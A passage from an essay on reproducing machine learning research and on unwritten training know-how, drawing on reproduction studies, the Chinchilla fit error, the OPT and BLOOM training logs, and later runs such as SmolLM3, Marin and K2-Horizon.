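The year of publication made no detectable difference, nor did whether the authors had released code that Raff did not look at.

Contact with the authors was the best single predictor of whether a paper could be reproduced. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. This resembles the case of Collins's laser builders, who succeeded only after talking to someone with a working laser. Some of the difference may have other causes. People who write careful papers may be more likely to answer questions, and Raff notes that a reply might also have made the reader more willing to keep trying.

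These results come from one person, and many of the papers described well-known algorithms that lecture notes also explained. Raff's failure to reproduce any paper that needed a cluster is more relevant to large language models, which nobody can train without one. Raff could not tell whether the software was immature or the papers left out details about how the authors had organised their clusters.

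Gundersen and colleagues worked under stricter conditions, spending at most 40 hours on each paper and never contacting its authors. Half of their 22 attempts succeeded at least partly. They succeeded for 6 of the 7 papers with both code and data, but for only 5 of the 15 with data alone. Incomplete or badly documented code hardly made a difference, as long as they could read it.

Authors now share more than they used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the proportion of empirical AI papers using open datasets rose from 68% in 2014 to 91% in 2024. It also estimates that the number of reproducible papers grew nearly 24-fold, but this estimate applies the success rates from Gundersen and colleagues' 22 papers to the whole field.

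The authors' code does not always reproduce the published number. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes a test of 1,463 results from 36 papers with official code at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The code gave a compatible number for 70.3% of the results. For the rest, the numbers disagreed or the experiment would not run with the available resources. *ReproRepo* (2026) collects 7,553 reproducibility problems that users reported in the public code of 1,149 papers.

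The newest figures on reproducing papers without their code come from AI agents, but the low success rates in *RECLAIM* partly reflect the agents' own limits. Even with code, data and weights, the best agent reproduced only 41% of the papers. *RECLAIM* does show clearly that papers often omit the compute required, since its researchers could take an estimate directly from only 20 of 100 papers.

In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes a much larger effort, a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants worked with agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but full reproductions of only 266, about 12%. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so whether a paper reproduces can depend on who tries it and how.

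### When the published result is wrong

Following a paper exactly can also fail because the authors made a mistake. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to work out how best to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They used three methods, and then trained a model called Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their third method fitted a formula for the final loss, L:

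L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, and the other two terms shrink as N and D grow.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked this formula without access to the original data. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, reading each model's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods agreed with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had used. The reported uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

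The mismatch had two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the last term of the formula by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The more precise value remained in comments in the paper's source file. They had also averaged the fitting errors across runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop before it found the best values. The original authors confirmed the second cause. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula, it gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods.

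At Chinchilla's compute budget, a reader who trusted the published formula would have trained a model about half the right size on nearly twice as much text. A careful reader could have noticed that the three methods disagreed, but could not have found either cause in the text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the Chinchilla paper's main advice is robust.

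### Tacit or only unwritten?

People could write down most of the missing information described here. OpenAI knows how many parameters GPT-4 has. Authors can name the version of a dataset, and anyone can now read about the error in the Chinchilla fit.

PPO shows how such a gap closes. Two independent libraries that closely follow OpenAI's last version score 398 and about 402 on Breakout, against 409 for the original, while a library that departs from it scores 201. The programmers of the first two libraries did not need to visit OpenAI, because its code was public. People outside the company then turned the code into a list that others can follow, and OpenAI could not control when they did so.

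Some research on AI agents uses "tacit knowledge" in a narrow sense. *What Papers Don't Tell You* defines it as the decisions that a paper omits but an agent can recover from other sources. This definition excludes a secret dataset that no other source describes, and any judgement that people can gain only by practice.

Judgement about data is probably the best candidate for knowledge that is tacit in the stricter sense, and a sense of which details matter is another. A list of 37 details does not rank them, and some have little effect. Engstrom and colleagues tested which ones mattered by training at least 80 agents for each reward in their comparison. That is feasible with small simulated robots, but nobody can afford 80 full-size training runs of a large language model to choose one setting, so teams rely on small tests and what they remember from earlier runs.

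## What do the training logs of OPT and BLOOM show?

In 2021 and 2022, Meta AI and the BigScience collaboration each trained a language model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and published their working notes. Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3, using what OpenAI had published about it, and BigScience built BLOOM. Both teams were new to this scale. Meta had released no ordinary language model with more than 13 billion parameters, and BigScience's earlier large run trained a model with 13 billion. Chips and software have changed considerably since then, so the notes are a historical record, but they show what two competent teams still had to find out after reading the papers.

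Meta AI released a 114-page logbook with OPT, citing publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. A programmer who posts as nharada called the logbook "the true secret sauce", meaning the tricks that make training work but are rarely published.

### Six weeks of false starts

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) covers the problems of the training run in about a page. Susan Zhang, one of the engineers, described the earlier attempts in several talks, and *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains notes on one of those talks. Five engineers had about 1,000 A100 chips for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days if nothing went wrong, which left two months to prepare.

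They spent October 2021 on about ten trial runs. The first used settings from other work at Meta. The second raised the weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and the loss stopped falling. The third moved closer to GPT-3's settings, and during it the team found a bug in the code that split the calculation between chips. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes based partly on the logbook, the bug had wasted some of the earlier runs. The engineers could not tell which of their conclusions about weight decay still held, so they changed the weight decay back, and later changed it again.

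Tests on smaller models caught a different mistake. Processing code had added extra escape characters, such as backslashes, to the training text. The loss fell nicely, but only because the model was learning to predict them.

Run 11, in early November, combined the team's best guesses. It started with a learning rate of 0.0003, five times the value in the GPT-3 paper, and became unstable within a few hundred steps. The engineers restarted it about ten times with lower learning rates and other changes, but at the end were still unsure whether the model was learning anything useful.

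In the middle of November the OPT team gave up on run 11 and began run 12, this time matching GPT-3 and NVIDIA's public training software, Megatron-LM, as closely as they could. The GPT-3 paper and the software agreed with each other, and there was some evidence that their settings worked at this size. Run 12 became OPT-175B. This counts in favour of treating papers as recipes, since the team made progress when it copied more and invented less. The match was not exact, though, because the new peak learning rate, 0.00012, was still twice GPT-3's.

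In the abstract of a Stanford talk, which Fu (2023) circulated in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, Zhang admitted that the process looked "rather haphazard". She explained that the team had too little computing time to test every choice separately. According to Teague, the engineers settled most decisions by arguing among themselves.

### Numbers that do not fit in 16 bits

Much of the instability came from the way the chips stored numbers. The traditional format uses 32 bits for each number, and shorter formats make training faster. According to the Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, NVIDIA added fast circuits for a 16-bit format, fp16, in 2017, and a year later Google designed another, bf16, for its own chips. Both formats use one bit for the sign, but they divide the other 15 differently between range and precision.

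| Format | Range bits | Precision bits | Largest number | Next number after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0000001 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.001 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.008 |

In fp16, multiplying 256 by 256 gives 65,536, which is too large to store, so the chip records infinity and the error spreads through the rest of the calculation. (The engineers' account of BLOOM uses 255 × 255 as its example, but that is 65,025, which fits.) Bf16 can store this result, but it is so imprecise that between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers.

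Very small numbers are a problem in fp16 too, because the chip rounds anything below about 0.00000003 to zero, and many gradients are smaller than that. The usual remedy is loss scaling. The program multiplies the loss by a large number S before the backward pass, which makes every gradient S times larger, and divides by S before it updates the weights:

gradient = (gradient of S × loss) / S

With S at 1,024, a gradient of 0.00000001 becomes about 0.00001, which fp16 can store. The program raises S when nothing has overflowed for a while. When something overflows, it skips that update and lowers S.

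Loss scaling is only a partial fix. It acts on the backward pass, so no value of S can keep the forward pass from producing a number above 65,504. And if the gradients keep growing, the program keeps lowering S until the small gradients round to zero again.

Engineers can also rearrange the arithmetic. In the part of a transformer called attention, the program multiplies two lists of numbers, A and B, and then multiplies the result by a small number n. If A·B comes to 100,000, it overflows before n can shrink it. Shrinking both lists first gives the same answer without the large number in the middle:

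n × (A · B) = (√n × A) · (√n × B)

The OPT team made this change during run 11. It also replaced GPT-3's activation function, GeLU, with a simpler one, ReLU. The usual approximation to GeLU cubes its input, which overflows fp16 once the input exceeds about 40.

OPT's chips supported bf16, and according to Teague, Zhang called the failure to consider it an oversight. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on an older chip, the V100, which does not support bf16, so the team would not have learned to use it from the GPT-3 paper. The format had been public for three years, and the team lacked only the knowledge that it mattered for training OPT.

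### The run that became OPT-175B

The final run used 992 chips and lasted about two months, until 6 January 2022. Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts due to hardware failures and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. The engineers took over 100 machines out of service during the run, which used 124 at a time. Before each manual restart, they paused the run, tested the machines and removed the faulty ones. Leaving the machines idle cost $2,500 an hour, according to a warning in the logbook.

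A typical entry reads "Node down - requeue for 12.52a", where a node is one machine and the number refers to the 52nd restart of run 12. In the forum discussion that nharada opened, one reader picked out a less routine entry, in which the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while adding spare machines.

Hardware failures cost time but did not harm the model. Loss divergence was more serious, and the team tried several things.

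One was to clip the gradients more tightly. Clipping limits the overall length of the gradient, ‖g‖, to a threshold c:

if ‖g‖ > c, replace g with g × c / ‖g‖

Gradient clipping shortens the update without changing its direction. GPT-3 used a clipping threshold of 1.0. The OPT team lowered the threshold to 0.3 early in run 12, which helped.

After more than thirty restarts, the team tried to change the optimizer. It was using a version of Adam, whose update is roughly

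change = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The simpler method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses neither average. The engineers tried to make Adam imitate SGD rather than install new code in the middle of a run. They set ε to 100, so that v hardly mattered, and multiplied the learning rate by 100 to compensate. They also meant to turn off the averaging in m, so that only the latest gradient would count. Six restarts later, they discovered that this last change had never taken effect and threw the results away. They then tried real SGD, which did not seem to help, but a bug had disabled the weight decay and the learning rate was probably too low.

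In the paper, Zhang and colleagues write only that progress soon stalled with SGD and that they went back to Adam. This is accurate, but a reader would naturally conclude that SGD does not work for such a model, even though the team never tested SGD fairly.

The engineers eventually got past divergences by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which they did repeatedly. They cut the rate from 0.00009 to 0.00006 to match GPT-3, then to 0.000054 and 0.00004, raised it to 0.00006 again, and later lowered it to 0.00003. Divergences tended to happen when the loss scale S collapsed towards zero and the outputs of the model's last layer grew sharply, so the engineers learned to look for a checkpoint where S was still at least 1 and after which those outputs would shrink.

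That rule came from weeks of watching charts, but it can be written in one sentence. It is much harder to explain when to restart a run because the loss is fluctuating and when to leave it alone. Model size didn't reliably predict how much trouble to expect either, since Zhang said that the 66-billion-parameter OPT model had been less stable than the largest one.

### BLOOM's rehearsal

Before training BLOOM, BigScience did a practice run with a model of 104 billion parameters. By 24 September 2021 it was uploading records of the run to a public folder, *tr8-104B-logs* (2021). Four months later the team had learned a good deal but had no usable model. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, which the project's engineers wrote afterwards, calls the run "a complete failure" and attributes this to fp16.

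That verdict is a little harsh. In *Train 8*, the plan for the run, the engineers wrote that they had no intention of completing it. They expected models above 100 billion parameters to be unstable and wanted to meet the problems early. So they made this one deliberately awkward. Most of a transformer's parameters are in its layers, and their number is about

12 × number of layers × width²

where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. A team can reach 104 billion with many narrow layers or a few wide ones. BigScience chose 32 layers with a width of 16,384, a ratio of 512 when the usual ratio was 150 to 200. The project's main page, BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models*, gives learning to deal with instability as the purpose of the extra width.

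As expected, the model became unstable. In the eleventh experiment, which began on 18 October, the engineers halved the learning rate to 0.00003. This helped until about step 11,500, when the loss rose sharply and took about 2,000 steps to come back down. They then put the experiment on hold and tried other things. *Lessons learned*, the team's summary, sorts the attempts by whether they worked.

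Lower learning rates helped, and so did waiting, though most runs that spiked never recovered. The engineers could sometimes rescue a failing run by going back to a checkpoint and skipping the text the model was training on when the trouble began. Google's engineers did the same with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, but never found the cause of the spikes. BigScience's list of failed fixes includes a different random seed, a more usual ratio of width to depth, a slower increase in the learning rate at the start, and the rearranged attention calculation that the OPT team also tried. Corby Rosset, an outside researcher, had suggested the rearrangement.

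Two changes made before training began helped most. One added a normalisation step, which rescales the numbers representing each token before they enter the first layer. The team came across it while experimenting with bitsandbytes, a public software library. The other adjusted the size of the random numbers the model started with.

### One number in the starting weights

A model's random starting weights usually come from a bell curve centred on zero. Its standard deviation, σ, sets how large the weights typically are, and Megatron-LM's default was 0.02. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) reports that the rehearsal could not get past its first few thousand steps until the team realised that 0.02 was far too large. Bekman was one of BLOOM's main engineers.

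The right value depends on the width, h. Each output of a layer is a sum of h products, each a weight times an input. Because the weights are random, positive and negative products partly cancel, and the sum grows with the square root of h rather than with h itself. A typical output is therefore about σ × √h times as large as a typical input. To keep this factor steady, σ has to shrink as the model gets wider. The team found a formula that does this in a 2019 paper on machine translation:

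σ = √(2 / (5 × h))

By then the engineers had narrowed the model to a width of 11,600, so the formula gave

σ = √(2 / (5 × 11,600)) = √(2 / 58,000) ≈ 0.0059

and they rounded this to 0.006. For BLOOM itself they used √(1 / (3 × h)), from a paper on a 530-billion-parameter model by NVIDIA and Microsoft, which gives slightly smaller weights.

| Model | Width h | σ | σ × √h |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT (2018) | 768 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
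| BigScience rehearsal, as first set up | 16,384 | 0.02 | 2.56 |
| BigScience rehearsal, after the change | 11,600 | 0.006 | 0.65 |
| OPT-175B | 12,288 | 0.006 | 0.67 |
| BLOOM | 14,336 | 0.00482 | 0.58 |

The default of 0.02 made sense for the models people were training when it became customary. Their width was about 1,000, for which the 2019 formula gives exactly 0.02. Attention multiplies two of these layer outputs together, so the rehearsal began with attention values roughly fifteen times as large as after the change, which risked overflow in a number format with a maximum of 65,504.

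OpenAI's papers would not have helped much, because a careful reader who traced the value back through them would have arrived at 0.02, which failed. The GPT-3 paper refers the reader to the GPT-2 paper, which describes an extra correction for the number of layers but gives no basic value. The 2018 paper on the first GPT gives 0.02.

The OPT team avoided the problem by copying 0.006 from a script in Megatron-LM's public code for a model of GPT-3's size. BigScience's software was also based on Megatron-LM, but its engineers started from the general default. A newcomer could easily make either choice, and couldn't tell from the code which of the hundred or so settings would delay them by a month.

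### The final BLOOM run

The final run started in March 2022 and took three and a half months on 384 A100 chips, with 32 more in reserve. The rehearsal had used older chips. In January, knowing that the A100 supported bf16, Olatunji Ruwase of Microsoft wrote a bf16 optimizer. It did most calculations in bf16 but added up the gradients in fp32. It also kept an fp32 copy of the weights, because a tiny update to a bf16 weight would often be lost to rounding. The OPT team had kept its weights only in fp16.

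Hugging Face credits bf16 with turning "a potential nightmare" into a fairly smooth run. It thinks the format's coarse rounding did little harm because later training steps correct earlier ones. Bekman and Foreman think the smaller starting weights were also crucial. The notes don't show how much each contributed, because BLOOM differed from the rehearsal in its chips, number format, starting weights and shape, and nobody tested these changes one at a time.

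Most of the recorded problems had nothing to do with learning. On 18 May 2022 the run froze while measuring the loss on held-out text, as it had done before. According to Bekman, writing as stas00 (2022), a diagnostic tool had this time captured what every process was doing, and a colleague, Daniel Hesslow, traced the freeze to PyTorch's data-loading code, where two processes were each waiting for the other. PyTorch's developers had supposedly fixed this bug, but other users were publicly reporting that it persisted. The team got around it by loading the held-out text in the main process, which slowed training by about 3%.

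The engineers also had to fit BLOOM into memory, so they divided its layers among the chips. Its vocabulary of 250,000 tokens made the table that turns tokens into numbers larger than an ordinary layer, at 7.2 gigabytes compared with 4.9. The engineers counted the table as a layer of its own when dividing the model, because the chips holding it would otherwise have filled up while the others had space to spare.

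### Two more sets of notes

*Resources* (2024), a list of public training logs, includes one for GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model that Tsinghua University trained in 2022. The GLM team stayed with fp16 and had increasingly frequent loss spikes. Some runs recovered, and others ended in invalid numbers. The team fixed this by shrinking the gradient for the token embedding table to a tenth. BigScience had changed the same part of its model in a different way. Since OPT and GLM both finished in fp16, bf16 was evidently not essential at this scale, though it seems to have saved a lot of work.

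In 2021, Stanford University's Mistral project (unrelated to the French company) ran into instability while training versions of GPT-2 hundreds of times smaller than OPT or BLOOM. Its researchers dealt with it by doing part of the attention calculation in fp32 and scaling the result differently in each layer. Because the models were small, they could train five copies at each of two sizes, with different random seeds. This made them less likely to mistake a lucky run for a successful fix, a safeguard that neither OPT nor BLOOM had.

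### Where the fixes came from

The main changes in the OPT and BLOOM notes came from four kinds of source: papers, public code, personal advice and trial.

| Change | Project | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's settings, weight decay of 0.1, clipping at 1.0 | OPT | GPT-3 paper |
| Starting weights of 0.006 | OPT | public code |
| Clipping at 0.3 | OPT | trial |
| Lowering the learning rate after a divergence | both | trial |
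| Leaving out parts of the dataset that upset small models | OPT | trial |
| Formulas for the starting weights | BLOOM | papers |
| Extra normalisation of the token table | BLOOM | public code, then trial |
| Skipping text around a spike | BLOOM rehearsal | trial |
| Rearranged attention (did not help) | BLOOM rehearsal | personal advice |
| bf16 | BLOOM | trial and personal advice |
| Avoiding the data-loading freeze | BLOOM | trial and a public bug report |

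About half of these were available online, but it was hard to know that they mattered. The GPT-3 paper, for instance, gives 0.95 for one of Adam's averaging settings. BigScience's rehearsal started with the usual default of 0.999, and the engineers switched to 0.95 only after finding that the model trained faster with it, though it did not stop the divergences. Readers similarly overlooked the film of fat in the Moscow sapphire experiments, although it too had been described in print.

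The changes that the teams found by trial are mostly simple enough for anyone to follow, such as lowering the learning rate and going back to an earlier checkpoint. A team that read this advice in advance would still have to decide when to make the changes and by how much, but it would not lose time trying SGD. BigScience's summary of what it learned from the rehearsal fits on about two pages.

Personal advice probably matters more than the table suggests. Engineers at NVIDIA and Microsoft warned BigScience against fp16 after training their own 530-billion-parameter model, and Hugging Face thanks both groups for answering many questions. A log may record an answer given by phone or chat only as a changed setting, with no source.

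The notes are a better guide to what a newcomer has to learn than to what an experienced laboratory knows. A team that had trained such a model before would not have needed ten runs to reach GPT-3's settings, and might have had other problems that don't appear in these logs. The sample is also biased towards success, because OPT and BLOOM were both finished, by teams with plenty of chips and enough staff to keep restarting. If Meta's three months had ended during run 11, it would have had no model to release and probably would not have published a logbook.

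## How much training know-how has since been written down?

In 2021 BigScience's engineers lost weeks because the software's default size for the random starting weights did not suit such a wide model. Hugging Face now lists that setting for eight recent models in its training playbook, beside the number format, learning rate and batch size (the number of tokens in one training step). Four of the rows read:

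| Model | Starting weights (σ) | Number format | Peak learning rate | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.006 | fp8 | 0.00022 | up to 62.9 million |
| Kimi K2 | "likely 0.006" | bf16 | 0.0002 | 67 million |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.02 | bf16 | 0.0003 | 4.2 million |
| SmolLM3 | 0.02 | bf16 | 0.0002 | 2.3 million |

A newcomer can now copy much of what the OPT and BLOOM teams learned by trial and error. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives 0.95 for the Adam setting that BigScience corrected only partway through its rehearsal. The K2-Horizon team also computed in bf16 and accumulated gradients in fp32, as BLOOM's engineers did. The report mentions each choice briefly, as an ordinary setting.

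### Know-how as software

Some of the old know-how has become routine by the last of Collins's four routes, in which somebody builds a machine that does the difficult part. Here the machine is a training framework, a program that splits a model across many chips, runs the training steps and saves checkpoints. Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, the two best-known older frameworks, each have more than 90,000 lines of core code, and Hugging Face rates both as hard for beginners. TorchTitan, a newer framework from the PyTorch team, has about 7,000 lines and fewer features. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab built its own software from a copy of TorchTitan.

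Recovery from hardware failures shows the change most clearly. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024. In a talk at Argonne National Laboratory, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Foreman (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software recovered from 99% of them without an engineer's help. OPT's engineers had restarted their run by hand at least 35 times, though it used only a sixteenth as many chips.

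Foreman describes how such software works on Argonne's own runs. A stalled job often still appears to be running, so a watchdog program checks whether it is still printing output. On a Friday night in May 2026, one job stopped printing after step 37. After half an hour the watchdog stopped it, and another program replaced a machine and restarted training. The log didn't show which machine was at fault, so the choice of which one to replace was a guess. The job then ran unattended to the end of its time slot.

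New methods can also reach the public frameworks quickly. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced methods for reinforcement learning on language models through seven frameworks. When a framework adopted a recent method, the median delay after publication was about 30 days, and one method reached five frameworks within a week. But only 37 of the 1,598 papers that proposed a general method reached any framework. Those papers were more likely to include tests on models with at least 30 billion parameters (41%, against 10% of the rest). A framework's choice of methods is therefore also a rough guide to which papers other people thought worth implementing.

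This packaged know-how needs upkeep. Foreman's group maintains a modified copy of TorchTitan and merged the original's changes into it 46 times in seven weeks. Any change might alter the random numbers, so after each merge the group runs 50 training steps and checks that the loss, gradient size and memory use exactly match the previous version's.

### Four faults in the launch of SmolLM3

Handbooks cover choices that software leaves to its users. After BLOOM, Bekman wrote a free book on machine learning engineering. Hugging Face has published guides to building datasets, training on thousands of chips and evaluating models. The company announced its model in *SmolLM3* (July 2025) and published the playbook less than four months later.

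The shared random seed that forced SmolLM3's restart was the fourth fault in the launch. More than a hundred test runs had revealed none of the four.

Training slowed sharply within hours of the first launch because the shared storage system was nearly full and kept moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset elsewhere and fetching them back. The engineers copied the full dataset onto every machine. They kept a spare machine with the data already loaded, because copying it to a replacement took an hour and a half.

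Training still slowed down at intervals. The engineers could reproduce the problem on any single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. The slowdowns shrank when they set the program to run for 32,000 steps instead of 3.2 million. They traced the problem to the dataloader, the code that feeds text to the model. It was building an index that grew with the number of steps, so they replaced it with the dataloader they had used for SmolLM2.

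The replacement dataloader made the loss noisier. This reminded the team of a bug from a few years earlier, when their code shuffled documents but not the pieces of text within a batch. The new dataloader had a similar fault, so one long, poor-quality file could fill a whole batch. The engineers reshuffled the data on each machine, which took about an hour.

They then relaunched and discovered the seed fault after two days. To confirm it, they trained a smaller model with and without the split between chips, and the split version did worse. They found the bug within a day of noticing that something was wrong. The restart and debugging used 46,080 chip-hours, a sixth as much as the main run.

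A reader of the playbook can avoid all four faults. But the team recognised the shuffling fault because they remembered an older one, and a reader who meets a fault other than these four will not have that memory to help them.

### Marin's unplanned phases

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, publishes its mistakes in unusual detail. Its retrospective on its first model, with 8 billion parameters, divides the run into five phases that "were not planned in advance". The team started on the best public dataset it could find and moved to a larger cluster when one became available. When the data began to run out, the team started a cooldown, which means lowering the learning rate while switching to better data. It then got more time on the chips, so it raised the learning rate again and changed datasets. When time ran short, it started a second cooldown. After 2.7 trillion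 tokens, the team noticed that it had been using Llama 2's settings for encoding word positions instead of Llama 3's.

The hardest problem came up in a side experiment. The model responded poorly to fine-tuning, so the team tried lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its value at the end of the first cooldown. The training loss slowly rose. Neither resetting the optimizer state nor removing weight decay helped. The engineers eventually recorded the size of the weights throughout the model and found that those in the last layer were growing out of control.

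That layer produces a number z, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns the logits into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Z, where Z = exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …

Adding 100 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. The ordinary loss depends only on the probabilities and does nothing to stop such a drift. A common remedy, z-loss, adds a small penalty:

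z-loss = 0.0001 × (log Z)²

Z-loss pulls Z, the softmax normalizer, back towards 1. When the Marin team added it, the loss stopped creeping up. The engineers had known about z-loss from the start but left it out to keep things simple because training seemed stable. Marin now uses it by default.

### The loss spikes in Marin 32B

In the summer of 2025 the team scaled the recipe up to 32 billion parameters. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that one person kept the run going on most days, and credits Google's chips and software for this. Google has an interest in that explanation, but the team was still strikingly small.

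The loss spiked much more often than it had in the smaller model. When Marin posted the chart online, some people thought the run was doomed, while others whom the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine. The loss recovered after each spike, so the engineers carried on.

Marin's retrospective on the larger model lists the team's attempts to stop the spikes. They clipped gradients at 0.2 instead of 1.0, then limited the size of the updates. At Luca Soldaini's suggestion, they also skipped unusually large updates, as the OLMo developers did. These measures made the spikes milder but did not stop them, and by step 80,000 the run could not continue. Rebuilding the optimizer state helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to another optimizer, Muon, also failed.

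The cure was a change to attention. The two lists of numbers that attention multiplies are called a query, q, and a key, k, and the result scores how relevant one token is to another:

score = q · k / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each list. The score can grow without limit as the entries grow. QK-Norm first rescales both lists to a vector length of √d, so the score cannot exceed √d unless the model learns to scale the lists up again. For Marin, d was 128, so the limit was about 11. The team added QK-Norm and kept the rest of the trained weights. The model returned to its expected course within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

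The OLMo team and Google DeepMind had already reported that QK-Norm helps prevent spikes. Marin's engineers had considered using it, but their 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it. They also noted that Meta had apparently trained much larger Llama 3 models without it. The published evidence supported either choice, and the team could not tell in advance which precedent applied to its run.

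The final cooldown went wrong too. The program shuffled the data by sending item x to position

(a × x + b) mod N

where N is the number of items. This is cheap, but if a is small, neighbouring items stay close together (with a = 1 the order hardly changes at all). Near the end, the training loss jumped to a new level and stayed there, although the loss on held-out text did not change. The team had also accidentally trained on questions from a mathematics test. Instead of raising the score, this left the model about 22 points behind the weakest comparison model, because the leaked questions were in a different format from the test's usual one. The engineers repeated the cooldown with a better shuffle and cleaner data. It took 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the training behind the final model.

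Other teams have had similar trouble with data order. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces regular dips in the loss to duplicate samples, which a sorting step had put at the same place in each of 16 parts of the dataset. These teams used different data-loading code, so a fix in one project would not have protected the others.

### What recent technical reports disclose

Several developers now publish detailed remedies for unstable training. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2 with MuonClip, a version of the Muon optimizer that shrinks the query and key weights when attention scores get too large. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) records no loss spikes in 17 trillion tokens of training with Muon. This does not conflict with Muon's failure to stabilize Marin, because Marin switched to it in the middle of a damaged run and had not tuned it properly.

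*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, or experts. Going back to an earlier checkpoint did not solve DeepSeek's problem, because the spikes returned. The engineers noticed that spikes always accompanied extreme values in the expert layers, and that the routing seemed to make these worse. They found two remedies:

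- The router chooses experts using the model's weights from some steps earlier, while the rest of the calculation uses the current weights. This adds about 20% to training time, so the program does it only for a while after a spike.
- The program limits certain values inside the experts to the range from −10 to 10.

DeepSeek's engineers did not fully understand why either remedy worked, so a reader who copies the remedies cannot predict when they will fail.

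DeepSeek credits OpenAI for the second remedy. *InfiX-V1* (2026) similarly takes part of its attention design from gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. Some of OpenAI's know-how has therefore become public, even though the company publishes little about its main models.

The fullest disclosure is *K2-Horizon*. The team released the weights, training data, code, 380 checkpoints and logs of 58 runs. The largest model has 375 billion parameters. A monitoring program checked the loss every half hour and restarted the run from an earlier checkpoint if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 in at least one of them. Engineers had to choose these limits for that run.

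During pre-training, the run went back past its latest checkpoint to an earlier one forty times. The loss spiked repeatedly around step 199,540, and training got past that point only after engineers went back more than 3,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the monitor restarted the run from step 200,500 more than forty times, until engineers went back another 500 steps. The team deliberately left the decision to go back further to people, and treated repeated failures at one step as a signal for an engineer to look. The OPT logbook shows that engineers on that project also used their judgement to decide how far to go back.

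The stability of a training run remains hard to predict from its written recipe. The K2-Horizon models with 7 and 32 billion parameters used the same recipe and saw the same data in the same order, but the smaller one had 43 of these longer rollbacks and the larger one had 13.

### What is still thin

One large gap in the published record is how teams choose and mix data. *DeepSeek-V4* lists the kinds of text in its corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, but its data section does not give their proportions. *K2-Horizon* calls the methods for building datasets the part of development that "open releases most rarely disclose". Even teams that publish their proportions cannot fully justify them. Marin repeated its better sources five or ten times during the second cooldown, in ratios the team set "more or less arbitrarily". Hugging Face tried two automatic methods for choosing a data mixture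 and found that neither beat careful manual tests.

Small experiments on data can also mislead. Marin's engineers tested supposedly high-quality sources, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia, by adding them to a nearly finished model's training data. The model got better at predicting similar text but worse at benchmark tasks. The team thought this was because these sources contain few multiple-choice questions and similar formats, which are common on the wider web. Adding a dataset of worked tasks fixed the benchmark problem, but using that dataset alone did not.

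There is plenty of public code for large-scale reinforcement learning but few public accounts of failure. Pan found that only 48 of 7,075 discussion threads in the seven frameworks reported a training failure. Given the OPT and BLOOM notes, it is hard to believe that the other users had no problems, so they may have solved them privately. DeepSeek's engineers mostly refer readers to their earlier papers for reinforcement learning settings, saying that the new values are close to the old ones. The K2-Horizon team released its reinforcement learning code and logs, which adds to the public record.

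Little has also been written about runs on tens of thousands of chips. The largest run in Foreman's list of public failure records is Llama 3's. In personal notes on training at this scale, Lockwood points to only two accounts, the OPT logbook and a ByteDance paper about a system for more than 10,000 chips. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no details of its hardware. Some problems appear only on very large machines. Foreman explains that loading PyTorch opens thousands of small files. When 50,000 processes do this at once, a step that takes seconds on a laptop can take minutes.

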